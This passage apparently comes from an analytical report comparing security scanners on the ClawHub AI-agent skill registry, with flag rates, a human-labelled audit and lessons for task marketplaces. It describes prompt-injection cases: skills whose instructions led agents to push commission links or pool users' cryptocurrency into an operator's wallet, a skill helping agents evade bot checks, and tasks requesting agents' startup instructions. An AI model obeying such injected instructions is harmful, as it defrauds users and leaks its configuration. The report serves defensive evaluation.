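SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of the malicious skills but 32.7% of the clean ones, which is harder to explain. Koc and colleagues attribute this to evidence in code and publishing records that SkillSpector does not fully examine. That could explain why it flagged malware no more often than other skills, but not why it flagged malware so much less often. They also counted the 1,247 skills with no usable SkillSpector result as unflagged. If ClawHub tended to block known malware before SkillSpector had finished, many of the 206 malicious skills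 could be among those 1,247. This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to treat 6.8% as SkillSpector's detection rate for harmful skills.

### Why ClawScan's verdicts are not ground truth

The verdicts in the table are model outputs, 99.6% of them from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Koc and colleagues call them "silver" labels to distinguish them from the gold standard of careful human labels. The data include some skills that people had independently confirmed as malicious, but the release omits those human labels.

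Using ClawScan's verdicts to grade the scanners would also be circular, because ClawScan reads the scanners' results before giving a verdict. VirusTotal's high share of malicious skills may partly reflect the weight ClawScan gives to VirusTotal's results. SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models and could make the same mistakes. ClawScan reported high confidence in 87% of its verdicts, but those ratings come from the same model that produced the verdicts.

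The three labels also combine separate questions, such as whether a skill discloses what it does and whether ClawHub should distribute it. ClawScan rated 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious, and "suspicious" means only that a user should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It did what it promised but also accepted commands in other ways that the listing did not properly disclose. A skill rated malicious openly helped agents get past websites' bot checks. It might never harm the person who installs it, but ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it.

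Neither case is the kind of prompt injection that matters for tasks. The nearest count comes from static analysis, which found wording typical of injected instructions in 433 skills, or 0.6%. That count has the usual weaknesses of pattern rules. In one of these cases, VirusTotal had also reported a detection, but ClawScan still kept the skill's rating at "suspicious", pending human review.

### The September audit

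Xiong and Zhang went further by having people judge a sample. They started with the 61,990 June listings that had a usable result from each of three scanners: a language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. Most of the skills they agreed on were ones that none of them flagged, and all three flagged only 446.

For a fair test, the reviewers had to see the same files as the scanners. ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline during the study, so Xiong and Zhang had only a copy from 20 March. They kept a skill only if its latest version in June matched that copy file for file. This left 276 skills, of which 122 had at least one flag and 154 had none.

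They then drew 180 cases, 80 with flags and 100 without, covering every combination of flags. Two people with software security experience labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. The final labels were 69 "flag" and 111 "do not flag".

"Flag" meant that a skill raised a definite concern that a person should review. The concern could involve privacy, money or data integrity, whether or not the skill's author intended harm. Access to something sensitive was not enough by itself to justify a flag. A skill got "do not flag" if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate.

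Because the sample did not include every group in proportion, each case received a weight, w, equal to the number of skills in the pool that it stood for. On average, a sampled case stood for about one and a half. The detection rate is then:

weighted sensitivity = (sum of w for "flag" cases that the scanner flagged) / (sum of w for all "flag" cases)

Xiong and Zhang report specificity, the share of "do not flag" cases that a scanner passed. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false-positive rate.

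| Scanner | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

The language model found by far the most cases that needed review, but it wrongly flagged almost one in five of the skills the reviewers considered adequate. Static analysis raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly four-fifths of the cases that needed review.

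The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool needed review, so a scanner that flagged skills at random would have had the same precision. VirusTotal's 51% is only a little better, and with a sample this small, its true precision in the pool could be from about 39% to 63%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, because it is mainly designed to recognise malware and the reviewers were answering a much broader question.

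Combining the scanners would have improved detection only slightly. Of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, about 37 (24%) still needed review. This implies that flagging a skill whenever any scanner did would have caught roughly 65% of the cases that needed review, with a false-positive rate of about 31%. Compared with the language model alone, the detection rate would have been about four percentage points higher and the false-positive rate about twelve points higher. These are estimates from a small sample, but they weaken the case for adding scanners and counting every flag. Koc and colleagues also favour several layers, but with a judge to weigh the evidence, which Xiong and Zhang did not test.

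The pool is also unusual in that it contains fewer than 1 in 200 of the listings that all three scanners covered. Its skills had not changed since March and were still listed in June, so it excludes anything ClawHub had removed as malware by then. Xiong and Zhang apply their rates only to those 276 skills. The 61% also cannot be used in the precision formula as a detection rate for malicious tasks, because a skill can need review without being malicious, and an injection may be easier or harder to detect than the problems the reviewers found.

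In the full registry, the language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. A marketplace reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 760 hours to check them all.

### Flag rates in March

In the spring, Holzbauer and colleagues had found even larger differences between scanners. They collected the scan results shown on ClawHub and on Skills.sh, a directory that links to skills on GitHub, and ran two more scanners themselves, one from the networking company Cisco and one based on GPT-5.3.

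| Scanner | ClawHub skills flagged | Skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.93% | – |
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | – |
| Cisco | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76% |
| Snyk | – | 7.69% |
| Socket | – | 3.79% |

VirusTotal flagged 36% of ClawHub skills in March but less than 8% in the snapshot from the end of May. The two figures probably measured different things, since skills cannot have become that much safer in under three months. OpenClaw's February pipeline used the verdict of VirusTotal's language model, whereas Koc and colleagues describe results from antivirus engines and reputation services. The mix of skills had also changed as the registry grew. Anyone comparing scanners needs to know which version of a service produced each result.

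Holzbauer and colleagues could compare five scanners on the same skills only on Skills.sh, where all five had examined 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five. Weak agreement is therefore not unique to the scanners ClawHub uses.

They suspected that most of the flags were false alarms. To test this, they selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 considered risky, then had a model check whether each skill matched the code and documentation of its surrounding GitHub project. Only 15 of 2,887 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This test excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project attached.

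The result supports the view that context shows many alarms to be false, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many skills are malicious. The model saw only short extracts from each project. Two people checked 18 projects by hand and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the group they sampled from could still be harmful. The author of a malicious skill may also control the whole project. In the OpenAgents case, the maintainers wrote both the repository and the requests for startup instructions, so a match between the two would have proved little.

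The March and September studies asked different questions, which explains much of why one suggests that scanners flag far too many skills and the other that they miss many. Holzbauer and colleagues asked whether skills were malicious, and few probably were. *ClawdPwned*, an early audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged 49 of them, about 2%, likely to be malicious. Xiong and Zhang asked whether a person should take a closer look, which was true of many more skills, so a scanner can flag too many by the first standard and still flag too few by the second.

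### Harmful skills that stayed available

Unit 42 studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked. ClawHub was already using VirusTotal and ClawScan, but not SkillSpector. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

Three of the five delivered malware for Mac computers, including programs that steal data. The other two are more relevant to tasks, because their instructions to the agent caused the harm. One presented itself as a financial adviser and had agents recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy cheaply before anyone else.

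The miss rate cannot be estimated from the five skills Unit 42 found among tens of thousands, because Unit 42 was looking for harmful skills and did not check a random sample. No one has shown whether the later pipeline would have caught them. The two financial skills would be a useful test of that pipeline, since an agent could follow either one as if it were a normal part of its job.

### What carries over to task text

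The coherence check should also work well for task marketplaces, which can compare a job's title, category and stated deliverable with what the description asks the agent to do. For example, repairing a login page does not obviously require a worker's startup instructions, whatever reason the poster gives for requesting them. Agentalent's access labels would make this comparison easier.

Static rules and language-model checks can examine a task description much as they examine SKILL.md. VirusTotal's antivirus engines would add little for plain text, but they could check attachments and any code that a poster supplies. ClawHub rejects skills that contain compiled Python files because A.I.G cannot yet inspect them. A task marketplace could likewise refuse attachments of any file type that its screen cannot read.

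The middle outcome, publication with a warning, is harder to copy. On ClawHub a person can read the warning before installing a skill, but the first reader of a task is often an agent. A task marketplace could instead hold suspicious tasks until a moderator reviews them, but if it marked tasks as suspicious as often as ClawHub marks skills, it would hold more than a third of them. The marketplace would need a much narrower definition of "suspicious", probably limited to requests that it bans for everyone.

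ClawHub's error rates are not a reliable forecast of error rates for tasks. Many of the warnings concern passwords, command-line access and permission to install software, which skills often need. A typical writing or research task needs none of these, so the same scanner might raise fewer false alarms on such tasks. Programming tasks are much more like skills, so false alarms might be just as common for them.

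A task marketplace can reuse the September audit's method more easily than its results. To check a sample of its own postings, it could likewise have two people label each task separately, without seeing the screen's verdicts. Xiong and Zhang could use only 276 of nearly 62,000 listings because the original files were no longer available, but a marketplace holds its own task text. If it saves each version with the screen's result, it can sample from everything posters have submitted, including the tasks it blocked.
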